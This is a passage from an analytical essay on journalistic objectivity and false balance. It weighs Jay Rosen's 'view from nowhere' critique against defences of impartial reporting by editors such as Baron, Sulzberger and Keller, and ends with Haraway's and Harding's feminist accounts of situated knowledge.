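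Taylor was probably right that the middle is a sensible guess for a reporter who has only the two claims to go on and no reason to think that one side exaggerates more than the other. Rosen's claim that the halfway point is no more likely to be accurate than "the one-fifth mark" seems too strong for this situation. In the bus example, the one-fifth mark, counting up from B's claim, is 36. This is close to the auditor's figure, but it jumps to 52 when A raises its claim, so it has the same weakness as the midpoint. No fixed fraction can make up for not looking at the audit. Once the two sides know how reporters choose a figure, they also have less reason to keep their exaggerations equal.

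*Special Interests and the Media* (2016), by the economist Jesse Shapiro, turns a similar argument into a formal model. A journalist knows the facts about a question with two possible answers. Each answer has an interest group behind it, which can pay to produce a claim that voters can't tell from a fact. Voters also suspect that the journalist may secretly work for one side and would then report that all the evidence points one way. An honest journalist who wants voters to believe future reports can therefore look independent by presenting the evidence as mixed. The interest groups only need to supply claims for the journalist to include, because the wish to tell both sides then "does the rest of the work", as Shapiro told ProMarket.

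Perhaps the most surprising result is that voters can end up worse informed on questions where the facts are more likely to be clear, because the side the facts contradict has an especially strong reason to manufacture a counter-claim. The distortion disappears on subjects where nobody suspects the journalist of working for a side, which fits Rosen's concession that the issue barely arises in reports of fires. It also shrinks if journalists disclose their politics, since a known Republican who reports that the climate is warming is unlikely to be doing it to help environmental groups.

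Shapiro applies the model mainly to climate coverage and sees the same pattern in the debate over vaccines and autism. Until 1979, the *Times* routinely quoted the Tobacco Institute on whether smoking causes cancer. But under a wide range of assumptions, voters in the model learn nothing. Shapiro admits this goes too far, because Americans did come to accept that smoking causes cancer. He calls his evidence only suggestive. The model shows that fear of seeming biased could produce false balance even if every journalist were well informed, but it doesn't show how much of the false balance in real newspapers comes from that fear.

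### Criticism from both sides

The bus example shows why complaints from opposing sides don't cancel out, but journalists often take them as a sign that they are being fair. Rosen understands why they do. In PressThink's *Clowns to the Left of Me, Jokers to the Right* (2010), he describes how the critics' "mutually incompatible charges seem to cancel each other out".

A reporter who gives any figure between the supporters' $20 million and the opponents' $100 million, whether $30 million or $60 million, will hear from supporters that it is too high and from opponents that it is too low. Once the opponents have raised their claim, even a reporter who prints their old figure of $100 million will hear from them that it is too low. The complaints show only that the reporter's figure is somewhere between the two sides' figures, not that the true cost is there too. If free buses would really cost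 $15 million, both sides would tell an accurate reporter that the figure was too low.

Dana Milbank, a humorous political columnist at the *Washington Post*, wrote a column about such complaints in 2009. Online commenters had called him a right-wing hack after he teased President Obama for sounding like a mortgage salesman, and had accused him of "pimping for Obama" after he criticised a "tea party" protest outside the White House. Rosen called him one of the most extreme ideologues in the business, meaning that he was extremely likely to see politics as two equally foolish camps with himself in between. That is a lot to conclude from a comic column, but the joke does depend on the two sets of insults cancelling out. Here they were even less likely than usual to do so, because the commenters were reacting to different columns, and each group could have been right about the one it had read.

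Rosen's other case also involved AIG. At a White House press conference in March 2009, Ed Henry of CNN asked Obama why he had waited days to express outrage at the bonuses AIG paid its executives after the rescue. "Because I like to know what I'm talking about before I speak," Obama said. Henry wrote on CNN's website that Democratic friends had teased him about the put-down, while Republican friends had thanked him for doing his job. Rosen thinks the mixed reaction delighted Henry because it seemed to prove his detachment. That is a guess about Henry's motives, and his question was a reasonable one to ask a president. How good it was depends on what Obama had known about the bonuses and when, which the reactions of Henry's friends don't show.

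### Innocence and savviness

Rosen calls the motive behind this the "quest for innocence", the effort to show in one's reporting that one has no political side or stake. He gave one of his fullest accounts of it in a Melbourne lecture, which he published on PressThink as *Why Political Coverage is Broken* (2011). He argued there that the quest also explains "horse-race" coverage, in which journalists ask who is ahead and what the strategy is, without taking a position midway between two sides. "Who's gonna win?" isn't an ideological question, so a reporter can answer it accurately, even boldly, and still seem to have no politics.

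Horse-race stories can be true, but Rosen complains that journalists favour true descriptions that also help them look innocent, and so leave some other true things unreported. He took an example from *The Australian*, which reported that unnamed Labor Party figures worried a row over same-sex marriage would dominate coverage of their party conference. He found it circular for the media to report how the party hoped the media would report on its conference.

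Rosen calls the outlook that goes with this kind of coverage "savviness". Savvy journalists present themselves as shrewd and unsentimental about how politics really works, and they admire politicians who win. In Rosen's account, they claim to be "closer to reality" than the people they write about, rather than to have a better argument. He quotes Jon Meacham, then the editor of *Newsweek*, who appealed in a column to "the reality that America is a center-right nation". On Rosen's reading, Meacham prefers moderates but presents this preference as an observation about the country.

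A preference for the centre is a political position too, though newsrooms are less likely to notice it. Friedersdorf (2010), in *Press Think*, quotes an interview in which Rosen borrowed a remark from Victor Navasky, former publisher of the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, that the centre has an ideology, as the left and right do. Rosen added that the news system has safeguards against too much left or right but none against excesses of the centre.

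David Bernstein, a political reporter at the *Boston Phoenix*, thought Rosen was actually disgusted with politics and was blaming the press for it. He wrote that politics is largely an inside game, and that people who dislike this have all the more reason to want it reported. He has a point, since private bargaining shapes what goes into a health care bill and voters ought to know about it. Rosen's complaint is stronger where stories about tactics crowd out stories about what a party proposes to do, but he gives examples of this without measuring how often it happens.

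### Whether it is partisan to blame one side more

Much of the US federal government shut down at midnight on 30 September 2013 because Congress hadn't agreed on a bill to fund it. House Republicans wanted to use the bill to roll back Obama's health care law. Two days later, in PressThink's *The production of innocence and the reporting of American politics* (2013), Rosen collected examples of journalists who blamed both parties. A *Washington Post* headline described the two parties as "united" in blaming each other. *Time* reported that they were trading blame. On NPR, Cokie Roberts regretted "the inability to come together to do the right thing".

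Rosen preferred a report David Espo of the Associated Press had written a few days earlier. Espo wrote that rebel House Republicans showed no sign of retreating from "their drive to use the threat of a shutdown" to uproot the law. Readers learn from that sentence who wanted what and how they meant to get it, whereas Roberts's remark would fit almost any failed negotiation.

Some of Rosen's readers thought he was simply taking the Democrats' side. One wrote sarcastically that apparently nobody could conceivably find fault with both parties, and that reporters were supposed to think like "a privileged, liberal NYU professor". Another, who signed himself Abadman, argued more carefully that Rosen was advancing a view about who was responsible, because he had called Espo's account fair and linked to two writers who blamed the Republicans. Abadman said that many of the Republicans had won election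 on a promise to repeal the law and were using the leverage the rules gave them, and that the president had himself postponed part of the law for big business. Abadman asked what authority reporters had to judge such a dispute that his next-door neighbour lacked.

Rosen mostly refused to argue. He banned the first critic after an exchange about Palestine, and said he had heard the complaint about liberal bias thousands of times and had nothing to say to it. Other readers gave better answers. Andrew Tyndall compared two reports by Chuck Todd of NBC. On Monday, Todd described a standoff between the Republican House and the Democratic Senate, and on Tuesday, a split among House Republicans over whether to tie the funding bill to the health law. The second report still presented two sides and favoured neither, but it was more precise. Tyndall thought Roberts was sloppy, not innocent, because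 she hadn't done the same. Abadman thanked him and said he hadn't looked at the situation like this before.

A former Capitol Hill reporter described asking a journalism professor what to do if one member of Congress said the moon was made of green cheese and another said it was a glass ball pushed by an angel. The professor said to report both and let readers decide. The reporter asked, "How is triangulating error to arrive at error helpful at all?" The professor answered that a career in journalism depended on doing it.

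These replies succeed where the dispute is about facts. Anyone could check who had tied the health law to the funding bill, and a reporter can say who did without judging whether they were right to. Whether the tactic was an outrage or a fair use of leverage is a question of value, and Abadman was right that reporters have no special authority over it. Much of the argument under the post made no progress because "fault" can mean either having done something or having been wrong to do it. In the bus example, a reporter can write that the opponents' figure is off by $70 million and the supporters' by $10 million, and leave readers to decide whether free buses are worth $30 million. Criticizing one side more than the other isn't partisan if the reporter would have written the same with the sides reversed.

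A reporter can still be partisan in choosing what to check. One who checked only the opponents' figures would be partisan even if every correction were accurate. A reader, Paul Lukasiak, raised a similar problem in a comment on PressThink's *What the campaign press should not be neutral toward* (2016). Two networks might both report Donald Trump's latest tweet and the latest WikiLeaks disclosure, yet give very different impressions by leading with one or the other. In that post Rosen had listed things journalists could properly support, such as verification, and oppose, such as demagoguery. He insisted that they should not join a party's team, but accepted that their judgments would be contestable, that some candidates would suffer more than others, and that committed supporters would take this for partisanship.

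One reader replied that it was partisanship, and asked who would guard the guards. Another said the test would be whether journalists applied the principles to a candidate they liked, which seems right. Rosen had proposed a similar test in his answer to Ambinder, using a labour union's newspaper as his example. If Walmart, a traditional enemy of the unions, started to treat organisers fairly, a good union newspaper would report it, even if that was awkward for the union's leadership.

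In PressThink's *Asymmetry between the major parties fries the circuits of the mainstream press* (2016), Rosen argued that journalists portrayed American politics as a contest between two similar parties because this gave them a comfortable place in the middle. He cited the political scholars Thomas Mann and Norman Ornstein, who described the Republicans as an "insurgent outlier" and warned that "a balanced treatment of an unbalanced phenomenon distorts reality".

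Liz Spayd, who followed Sullivan as public editor of the *Times*, was unconvinced by this kind of criticism. In a column quoted in MetaFilter's *Both sides do it!* (2016), she wrote that critics of false balance really wanted journalists to apply "their own moral and ideological judgments" to the candidates. Talking Points Memo's *The Crisis at The Times And That Public Editor Piece* granted that she had found real shortcomings, but mostly in clumsy versions of the argument. It held that balance as journalists now practise it is bound to conflict with accuracy. *Jay Rosen’s dishonest double game* (2021), from the conservative blog Power Line, objected more bluntly than Spayd, calling Rosen a "hardcore partisan leftist" who wanted reporters to treat the Republicans as an authoritarian force and the Democrats as a normal party.

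Power Line's objection has some force against the claim about the parties, because no auditor can settle how abnormal a party is and most of the politicians Rosen uses as examples are Republicans. The objection is much weaker against the argument about incentives. In the bus example, the midpoint moves toward whoever exaggerates more, whatever their politics, and a conservative who thought reporters were indulging Democrats could make the same argument.

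## The case for impartial reporting

Editors who defend impartial reporting mostly agree with Rosen about the phony mean. Martin Baron, who ran the *Boston Globe* and then the *Washington Post*, said in a 2023 lecture that objectivity "is not false balance or both sidesism", according to Brandeis University's *Defending objectivity in journalism*. A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of the *New York Times*, says in *Journalism's Essential Value* (2023) that quoting every side for show is lazy journalism that people acting in bad faith can easily exploit. He also admits that newsrooms did it partly to appear independent, which is close to Rosen's second charge. But he thinks the press has since changed and that critics of false balance are "fighting the last war".

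Baron and Sulzberger still want reporters to keep their opinions out of the news, though Sulzberger acknowledged that even some of his own newsroom at the *Times* disagreed (Folkenflik, 2023, *'New York Times' publisher*).

### Having an opinion and setting it aside

In October 2013 the *Times* published an exchange between Bill Keller, its former executive editor, and Glenn Greenwald, a lawyer turned blogger who had reported on US surveillance for *The Guardian* using documents from Edward Snowden. According to an article archived by News Sniffer, Keller wrote that impartial journalists "have plenty of opinions", but that they often produce more substantial and credible work by setting those opinions aside to follow the facts. He also admired America's crusading journalists, from the pamphleteers to the best activist bloggers, and said their passion had at times brought about real reforms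 (Poynter, 2013).

Keller defends impartiality as a rule about what reporters do, as Walter Lippmann did. Baron (2024), in *The Case for Objective, Investigative, and Local Journalism*, also appeals to Lippmann, and compares reporters with judges and doctors, whom we expect to be objective even though they may have opinions.

Suppose the reporter covering the free bus plan takes the bus to work and badly wants the plan to pass. She can still call the auditor, print the $30 million estimate, and ask the plan's supporters why their figure is lower. She would be lying if she told readers she had no view about free buses, but she might well be telling the truth if she said her view hadn't decided what went into the story. Her editor could partly check that claim by asking whom she had called and what she had left out.

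Sulzberger likewise says that a reporter needn't be "a blank slate". A reporter who grew up where police violence was a daily worry may rightly be more sceptical of police accounts. In Sulzberger's view, this reporter goes wrong only by dismissing everything the police say or playing down a rise in crime.

These arguments answer the claim that objectivity is a myth because nobody is unbiased, but Rosen doesn't make that claim. He objects to what PressThink calls "a public showing" of having no views. Keller admitted in a column that he had opinions, but readers wouldn't find that admission in the news pages. A reporter could follow Lippmann's method perfectly and still give readers the false impression that she has no views.

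The *Times* has rules of both kinds. Its reporters confirm information with several sources and let people accused of wrongdoing respond, which improves a story whatever readers think of the reporter. Other measures mainly affect what readers can see. Joho the Blog's *[2b2k] Margaret Sullivan on Objectivity*, live notes on a talk by the paper's public editor, describes how a new Jerusalem bureau chief drew criticism for the people she praised on Twitter. The paper assigned an editor to work with her on social media. This may have protected the paper's reputation, but it made her sympathies harder to see and did not make her articles more accurate.

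Newsrooms have also applied the norm unequally. Sulzberger concedes that news organisations sometimes used the word "objectivity" to suggest that minority journalists couldn't fairly cover their own communities, while rarely asking whether white men could fairly cover white men. In reply to Baron's defence, The Nation argued that news organisations' other accomplishments shouldn't excuse systemic racism and sexism. That seems right, though Keller's and Baron's version of the norm would have helped minority journalists. If the rule is about conduct, an editor has to point to something a reporter did rather than to who the reporter is.

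### What declaring a view does to a reporter

Sulzberger grants that announcing one's biases can look more honest than hiding them. But he worries that journalists who believe in their own righteousness may become more rigid in their convictions, and that they will eventually discover a fact that hurts the cause they have publicly joined.

Rosen (2010) came close to the same problem in *Fixing The Ideology Problem in Our Political Press*, when he replied to Marc Ambinder of *The Atlantic*. He suggested that Ambinder add a summary of his political perspective to his biography, so that readers could apply "whatever discount rate they want". Ambinder wouldn't have to take a position on every issue, as a candidate would. He could also publish a list of perhaps forty politicians he admired and ten he had major problems with, giving his reasons. Rosen foresaw that reporters would ask what happens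 to their credibility when one of their heroes turns out to be a liar, but he answered only that reporters have instant objections to everything. The objection is serious, because a reporter who has publicly explained why she admires a senator will find it more embarrassing to report the senator's fraud.

Five months later Ambinder gave up political blogging, and his farewell post reads partly as a report from someone who had tried writing with a declared view. He was happy for readers to know where he stood on gay marriage and climate science. But he had tired of having to have a point of view, as a blogger must, and also "be confident that it is the correct point of view". According to Snarkmarket's *Was Marc Ambinder actually a blogger?*, he wrote that a writer can "fabricate a view from somewhere", just as a writer can fabricate a view from nowhere in Rosen's sense. He looked forward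 to no longer having to turn every piece into a conclusive argument by a web personality called Marc Ambinder. When someone later asked him on Twitter whether he had meant that a view from somewhere can be more restrictive than a view from nowhere, he replied that he guessed he had.

Ambinder's experience suggests that the pressure comes more from an audience that expects a consistent character than from disclosure itself. The Snarkmarket post made a similar point, noting that he had chosen a crowded field and an insider's persona to stand out, and that plenty of bloggers worked differently. Disclosing in a biography that he leaned one way on health care wouldn't have obliged him to argue for that position every day.

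The other difficulty is that reporters have a stake in their views before they declare them. WHYY's *Glenn Greenwald, face of the new journalism* reports that Greenwald thinks journalists should state their opinions up front, and one of Baron's own examples supports his case. In *Our Shared Ethical Compass*, a keynote speech at a journalism ethics awards ceremony, Baron (2026) asked whether some journalists had avoided looking hard at President Biden's mental and physical decline for fear of helping Donald Trump. He guessed that they had. If he is right, these journalists acted on a political preference that many of them had never announced, so readers did not know to allow for it.

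Sulzberger's evidence about outlets with declared aims is also mixed. He cites Fox News, which put validating its audience or helping a political side ahead of the facts. But Fox used the slogan "fair and balanced" for about two decades, so it is a weak example of the risks of declaring an aim. He also praises the Marshall Project, which openly wants to remake criminal justice and hasn't let this skew its facts, and CoinDesk, which was set up to support the cryptocurrency industry and broke a story that threatened that industry.

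So declaring a view probably makes it harder to change one's mind, while keeping quiet makes it easier to get away with not changing it. Reporters can address both problems by testing their first idea of a story. In an interview with PBS, Keller described "reporting against your sources", which means looking for the people most likely to contradict what you have heard and then showing your work. Baron recalled a habit of Paul Taylor, the reporter who had confessed to seeking refuge in the middle. Taylor wrote down what he expected a story to be before he reported it. If his view of the story was exactly the same when he finished, he concluded that he hadn't done enough reporting. This test is a little unfair when a reporter's first guess was right, but it makes reporters confront their preconceptions, even if no one else sees the note.

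### Room for views the reporter dislikes

Scott Rosenberg said that "he said, she said" reporting forced reporters to give space to views they disagreed with. PressThink also quotes him as saying that reporters were often making an argument of their own, and that under the objectivity standard they usually made it covertly. A requirement to quote the other side was therefore useful because it didn't depend on reporters admitting, or even noticing, which side they were on.

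In early coverage of the Covid pandemic, reporters were too sure which views deserved a hearing. Sulzberger thinks they were right to be intensely sceptical of the Trump administration, which was spreading inaccurate information. But they were not sceptical enough of an emerging consensus among scientists and officials. They were too quick to dismiss the theory that the virus had leaked from a laboratory, and they asked too few questions about long school closures. Reporters who disliked the people promoting the laboratory theory had an extra reason to ignore it, and a habit of hearing opponents out would have helped.

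Sulzberger also cites the case of trucks carrying American aid to Venezuela, which caught fire after security forces blocked them at the border. Prominent world leaders blamed the government of Nicolás Maduro, but the *Times* examined video footage and found that a petrol bomb thrown by an anti-government protester had most likely started the fire. Sulzberger offers this as proof that journalists must be open to the idea that a tyrant is innocent of a particular crime. It is good proof of that, but the reporters reached their finding by studying the footage and reporting what they saw, as Rosen wants, rather than by giving Maduro's side equal space.

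Deciding which disputes are open is harder. Sulzberger rejects quoting fringe positions where the facts are beyond reasonable dispute, as with the reality of climate change, but otherwise wants journalists to "err on the side of treating areas of serious political contest as open". He lists the principle that people shouldn't be tortured as settled, but the question of which methods of coercion are acceptable in a war zone as still open.

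The argument over waterboarding belonged on both lists, because disputing the word "torture" turned a settled question into one about acceptable coercion. A newspaper that treats a question as open whenever politicians seriously contest it will struggle to resist that shift, as the *Times* did until 2014. Sulzberger's rule works much better for the laboratory theory, because evidence could eventually count for or against it, whatever officials called it.

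### One newspaper for readers who disagree

Sulzberger's broadest argument is that a democracy needs a "common fact base" that people of different politics can use when they argue. Margaret Sullivan made a more modest version of the point in her talk. She thought White House reporters should keep their politics to themselves, because she couldn't see how it helped if readers distrusted them in advance for being "in the tank" for somebody. When an audience member asked whether openness about reporters' politics would lead people to listen only to sources they agreed with, she said it would further fracture an already fractured environment.

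Sulzberger opens his essay with a news story that tested this ideal. In September 2018 the *Times* reported that Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, had suggested secretly recording President Trump and had raised the possibility of declaring him unfit for office. Rosenstein was overseeing the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. Republicans attacked the report, as the paper expected. Many of Trump's opponents were also furious, because they thought it gave him a pretext to fire Rosenstein and end the investigation. One reader wrote that the news value wasn't worth the damage.

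Anger from both sides doesn't show that the paper was right, any more than it did in Dana Milbank's case. The better defence is that what Rosenstein had said mattered to readers on both sides. Those who thought Trump unfit would want to know that one of his own senior officials had shared the worry, and so would those who suspected officials of plotting against him. An editor who held the story back to protect the investigation would have kept that information from both groups.

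Rosen could accept all of this and still deny that the paper needed to appear to have no view. His union newspaper would also print facts that embarrassed the union. He told Ambinder that a primary commitment to reporting separates journalists from advocates, and that "declining to express a view does not". Reticence hasn't kept the trust of both parties, either. Sulzberger himself cites figures showing that 70 percent of Democrats and 14 percent of Republicans trust the media at least a fair amount. He blames much of the gap on years of political attacks on the press, and the numbers don't show that declaring views would have narrowed it.

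Editors can also easily confuse serving readers who disagree with trying to please them. In his 2026 speech, Baron criticised the new owner of CBS and the head of its news division for setting out to appeal to the centre right and the centre left. He called this "a political goal" and predicted trouble when a solid story fell outside that range. An editor who seeks these readers' approval also ends up at the phony mean, by splitting the difference between two audiences instead of two sources.

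Some readers may not want one outlet for everything. David Weinberger, who took the notes on Sullivan's talk, cares about accurate facts but turns to people who share his first principles when he wants to know what an event means. Newspapers have long met this need partly by printing columnists alongside the news. In *Old testament and new testament journalism*, Rosen argued that Greenwald's mixture of argument and information was older than Keller's model and placed it in the tradition of the pamphleteer Tom Paine. According to O'Donovan's (2013) summary of the post, the next step was to build news organisations that try to combine the two kinds of journalism.

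### When the reporter doesn't know who is right

Sulzberger thinks questions with clear answers are far less common than those where the facts are unresolved or people can reasonably disagree. Baron compares reporters at the start of a story to people looking through a keyhole. A reporter who can see only that much can honestly write "the mayor says the contract was legal" but not "the contract was legal."

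Rosen conceded a good deal when Ambinder asked about such cases. He accepted that reporters may have to set out two accounts and say they can't choose, and wrote that "detachment is not an evil in journalism". His test of intellectual honesty is whether you can paraphrase somebody's argument so that they recognise it as theirs, and he thought this took detachment. He objected only to "theatrical" uses of detachment, where the point is to be seen as detached. Either an outspoken partisan or a reporter with no declared opinions could pass or fail the paraphrase test.

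The defence is weaker when the reporter could find out the relevant facts. In 2009 the *Washington Post* reporter Paul Kane quoted Olympia Snowe, a Republican senator, who warned that relations in the Senate would suffer if Democrats pushed a measure through with only fifty votes. His report didn't mention that she had voted to do the same thing when her own party had a majority but fewer than sixty seats. Kane thought it was too much to expect him to include this. "We reported what Olympia Snowe said," he protested, according to PressThink. The quotation was accurate, but her vote was on the record, and knowing about it would have changed how readers judged her warning. Kane could have mentioned the vote without saying that she was wrong about the Senate.

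Ambinder then raised a conflict between two of Rosen's principles, openness and holding the powerful to account, that Rosen's list hadn't dealt with. Ambinder was learning how *Rolling Stone* had come to write its article about General Stanley McChrystal, the US commander in Afghanistan. He could have published everything he knew that night. But to work out who was responsible for what, he needed to use this information to get more, and he would never be able to name all his sources. The Dish's *Against The View From Nowhere* quotes him explaining that he expected to sacrifice some openness for accountability. He promised to tell readers about his sources' biases as well as he could, so they would know he was withholding something.

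### Conclusions and concealment

Both sides want reporters to get the facts right and not to invent a balance that the evidence doesn't support. Part of their remaining disagreement is a misunderstanding. Michael Scherer of *Time* summarised Rosen as wanting reporters to take sides in disputes "when facts can be ascertained". Rosen objected that he had asked reporters to call out lies and distortions, and suggested that journalists who mistake this for taking sides will avoid doing it.

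They do disagree about whether reporters should publish the conclusions they reach. Freivogel, in *Can Greenwald be trusted with journalism’s future?*, describes Keller's model as letting the reader decide, and Greenwald's as disclosing beliefs and asserting facts that support them. Rosen cited Ezra Klein as a journalist who made his views on health care reform known in the *Washington Post* while reporting on it credibly. Baron is more afraid of journalists who decide within minutes who is right, and Harvard Gazette's *Warning for journalists* (2024) reports that he prefers digging for truth to the "moral clarity" some journalists demanded in 2020.

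Baron's comparison with judges suggests a compromise. Judges keep their votes in elections private, but they announce their verdicts and give reasons that others can examine. Sullivan drew a similar line. She thought readers benefited from the *Times* Washington bureau chief's views on economics, a subject he knew well, but not from knowing how he had voted. Likewise, if the bus reporter finds that the opponents' estimate double-counts drivers' wages, she can say so and show the sums. Readers can check that conclusion but not her hope that the plan will pass, although knowing about that hope might make them look harder at her sums.

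The other disagreement is whether withholding a view means concealing it. A judge who doesn't discuss politics deceives nobody, because everyone knows that judges have political views. Whether withholding something conceals it also depends on what it is. Sullivan discussed a *Times* correspondent whose son joined the Israeli army while the correspondent was covering Israel. She found the situation problematic and didn't know whether the paper should have moved the father. A paper that didn't disclose such a fact would be concealing something most readers would want to know. It's less clear that they would want to know a city reporter's opinion about bus fares.

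It also depends on whether readers know that reporters have views and are keeping them back. Sulzberger says so plainly, but in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, a magazine for people who follow the press. The *Times*'s own research found that many loyal readers didn't realise its journalists go to the places they write about. Readers who don't know that are unlikely to know how the paper handles its reporters' opinions. An editor who wanted to practise reticence without misleading anyone could explain the practice in a sentence where readers of the news would see it.

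This wouldn't satisfy Greenwald, because a reader who learns that the bus reporter has an opinion still doesn't know which one, and so can't tell which way to correct for it. Sullivan worried that readers who did know would stop reading before they got to the auditor's figure.

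## The case that all knowledge comes from a position

Keller, Baron and Rosen disagree about what reporters should tell readers about their views, but all three think a reporter can usefully step back from those views while working on a story. In the 1980s, feminist critics of science, working separately from the press critics, made the more radical argument that every account comes from some position, and that people who believe they have left theirs behind misunderstand how knowledge works.

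### Haraway's god trick

Haraway (1988), in *Situated Knowledges*, calls this mistake the "god trick" of "seeing everything from nowhere". One of her examples is the colour pictures of the outer planets in a book celebrating the National Geographic Society's centenary. Space probes had sent back digital signals, which people then assembled into images and coloured. The book presented the results as snapshots, as if the reader were there at the moment of discovery. Haraway objects that the choices behind the pictures have disappeared from view, though she doesn't doubt that the planets exist or that the pictures are informative.

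She thinks eyes are selective too. While walking her dogs, she wondered how the world looks to an animal with few colour-sensing cells and a large part of its brain devoted to smell. A human eye, a dog's nose and a space probe each pick up some of what is there, depending on how they are built.

Haraway bases her case for "situated knowledges" on responsibility. She calls claims irresponsible, meaning "unable to be called into account", when people hide the position they made them from, because critics then can't tell which choices to question. Stating the position lets critics find those choices and lets others compare the account with what they see from elsewhere. She therefore concludes, against the usual view, that only a partial perspective can be objective.

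The argument seems to claim too much when applied to astronomy, where a rival team could check an anonymous picture of Jupiter by sending another probe. It is more convincing for news, because few readers can attend the council meeting they read about.

Haraway also thinks that some people can pass as having no position much more easily than others. She calls white men "unmarked", meaning that people treat a white man's account as a description of what is there but treat a woman's account as a woman's view. Sulzberger conceded that newsrooms had applied the same double standard to minority journalists.

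### Harding's strong objectivity

The philosopher Sandra Harding turned this into advice about method. She argues that the conventional idea of objectivity sets too low a standard. Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, points out that when different teams repeat an experiment, they can detect the influence of values that differ between them, but not of values they all share, because shared values affect every team's results in the same way. Scientists also apply their rules mainly to testing hypotheses, and much less to choosing a problem or defining its terms, so shared assumptions often enter the research before testing begins.

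Suppose everyone covering the free bus plan works office hours. They disagree about the plan, so they catch each other's mistakes, and the paper reports the auditor's $30 million figure. But nobody asks what free buses would do for a hospital cleaner whose shift ends at midnight, an hour after the last bus. No one left the question out on purpose, and more fact-checking wouldn't reveal that it was missing. Hallin's sphere of consensus is a similar blind spot.

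Harding's remedy is to start research from the lives of people whom existing arrangements serve badly. In an example she takes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, women did most of the work of feeding, cleaning and nursing other people, which left men free for abstract work. The better the women did this caring work, the less the men noticed it as work. Researchers who began from the men's day could take the caring for granted as natural to women, but those who began from the women's day had to ask why it fell to them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* gives a simpler example from Terri Elliot, in which one visitor approaches a building without a thought and sees only the entrance, while a visitor in a wheelchair sees a stack of stairs and no ramp.

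Harding looks to such lives for questions rather than answers. The cleaner may not know why the last bus leaves at eleven, so a reporter would have to ask the transport department.

Harding calls her fuller standard "strong objectivity". It requires researchers to put themselves "on the same critical, causal plane" as the things they study. If they explain other people's beliefs by upbringing, income and the assumptions of the time, they have to look for the same causes behind their own, including the beliefs they are sure are true.

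Harding considers why she doesn't keep neutrality as the goal and just improve the method. One of her answers is that even the best results will contain assumptions that later generations notice. That is surely right, but it shows only that researchers won't reach neutrality, and Nagel's reply about incompleteness applies here, that an aim can be worth having even if nobody fully achieves it. Harding herself wants to distinguish how a group would like the world to be from how it is. Lippmann wanted reporters to make the same distinction, so she disagrees with him less about the aim than about how much of the work his method covers.

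### Wallace and Marketplace

Linda Steiner made a similar criticism of journalism in a conference keynote, according to snurb.info's *The Problem with Objectivity in Journalism* (2017). She said journalists with a thin, procedural idea of objectivity tend to choose straightforward stories. The procedures improve fact-checking but not the choice of topics.

Earlier that year, Lewis Raven Wallace had lost a job over a related argument. Wallace, who is transgender, was a reporter for Marketplace, an American public radio programme about business and the economy. Days after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, Wallace published a personal blog post titled "Objectivity is dead, and I'm okay with it". Wallace argued that a transgender journalist can't be neutral about whether transgender people should have a full place in society, and that journalists can check facts and tell the truth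 without pretending to have no values. Managers took Wallace off the air, saying the post broke the programme's ethics code. Wallace removed the post, then put it back up, and Marketplace dismissed Wallace. *The View from Somewhere* (2019), Wallace's book, places the episode in a longer history of American editors using objectivity to discipline or exclude reporters, among them Black and gay journalists and union activists.

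As with Juan Williams at NPR, the dispute was about a journalist's public statements outside the programme, not an error in a news report. But Wallace's case shows a problem with reticence that Williams's didn't. A reporter can keep an opinion about bus fares private, but readers who know that a reporter is transgender will assume an opinion about transgender rights whatever the reporter does. They are less likely to assume one about a colleague who isn't transgender, although the colleague may well have one. Requiring both to stay silent therefore looks equal but protects the colleague's appearance of neutrality better than Wallace's.

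Wallace also wanted journalists to stand up for marginalised people. That may be a good idea, but it doesn't follow from the claim that nobody is neutral. If everyone has a position, so do people who want transgender people to have fewer rights, and choosing between these positions takes a moral argument.

### Three answers about stepping back

Nagel, Rosen and Haraway disagree about whether stepping back from one's position improves an account. Nagel thinks it does, though the account will always miss some of what is real. Rosen agrees that stepping back helps, but objects when journalists claim to have left their position behind completely.

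Haraway praises "passionate detachment" and hopes people will learn to "see faithfully from another's point of view", so she wouldn't tell Ben to stick with his first impression that the office is cold. But on her account, when he considers how the room feels to Ana and then looks at the thermometer, he has moved between positions and is no closer to having none. Somebody designed the thermometer, calibrated it and hung it on one wall. Ben would be wrong to announce that twenty degrees was simply the temperature of the office, when Ana's desk is next to the radiator.

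Nagel could accept all of that and point to the theory of heat behind the thermometer, which a creature with different senses could also use. This theory is hard to see as just another position, so Nagel's answer looks better for physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* includes "the view from nowhere" and Bernard Williams's "absolute" conception among the ideas of objectivity that feminist philosophers criticise. Haraway's notes don't mention Nagel, and some of this criticism doesn't apply to him, because he insists that an objective account should admit its own incompleteness.

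For most journalism, though, Haraway's picture seems closer to the truth. No theory of buses can account for the views of the cleaner, the driver and the taxpayer in the way the theory of heat accounts for Ben's and Ana's. A reporter who sets aside her own interest in the plan still has to decide what a bus service is for before she can decide which facts matter. The best she can do is look at the plan from several positions and tell readers which ones.

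Haraway also goes further than Rosen, who objects only to journalists asking for trust on the grounds that they have no view. Her objection would apply even to a reporter who never asked for this but privately believed that she saw things from no particular position.

### Relativism

Haraway and Harding think every account comes from a position, but both reject the relativist conclusion that all accounts are equally good. Haraway calls relativism "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally". She argues that relativists perform the god trick too, because someone who declares all positions equally good is claiming to have compared them from outside. Harding adds that some positions are better than others for particular questions. This is often uncontroversial. For example, a mechanic is better placed than a car's owner to know what is wrong with the car. Harding also thinks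 old scientific claims about women, such as that a woman's uterus wanders around her body when she studies mathematics, are false, rather than true for the men who believed them.

Durham (1998) argues in *On the Relevance of Standpoint Epistemology to the Practice of Journalism* that conventional objectivity itself becomes relativism in practice because it fails to consider whether competing claims are valid. The *Times* story about Greenberg and AIG fits this description well.

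Helen Longino raised a harder form of the objection. Anyone who says that one position is better than another needs a standard, and if the standard also comes from a position, the argument seems circular. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kristina Rolin replies that this follows only if standards must rest on foundations independent of any position. People can instead rely on whatever neither side currently has reason to doubt, such as a timetable, and question it later if they need to.

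Rolin's reply works for many factual disputes. When archaeologists who paid attention to gender studied netting, basketry and skeletal remains, they widened the evidence and prompted a new look at established hypotheses. Their colleagues could examine that evidence without being feminists. The reply helps less with Harding's sweeping claim that "democracy-advancing values" have systematically produced less distorted beliefs, because people who disagree about politics may also disagree about which beliefs are distorted.

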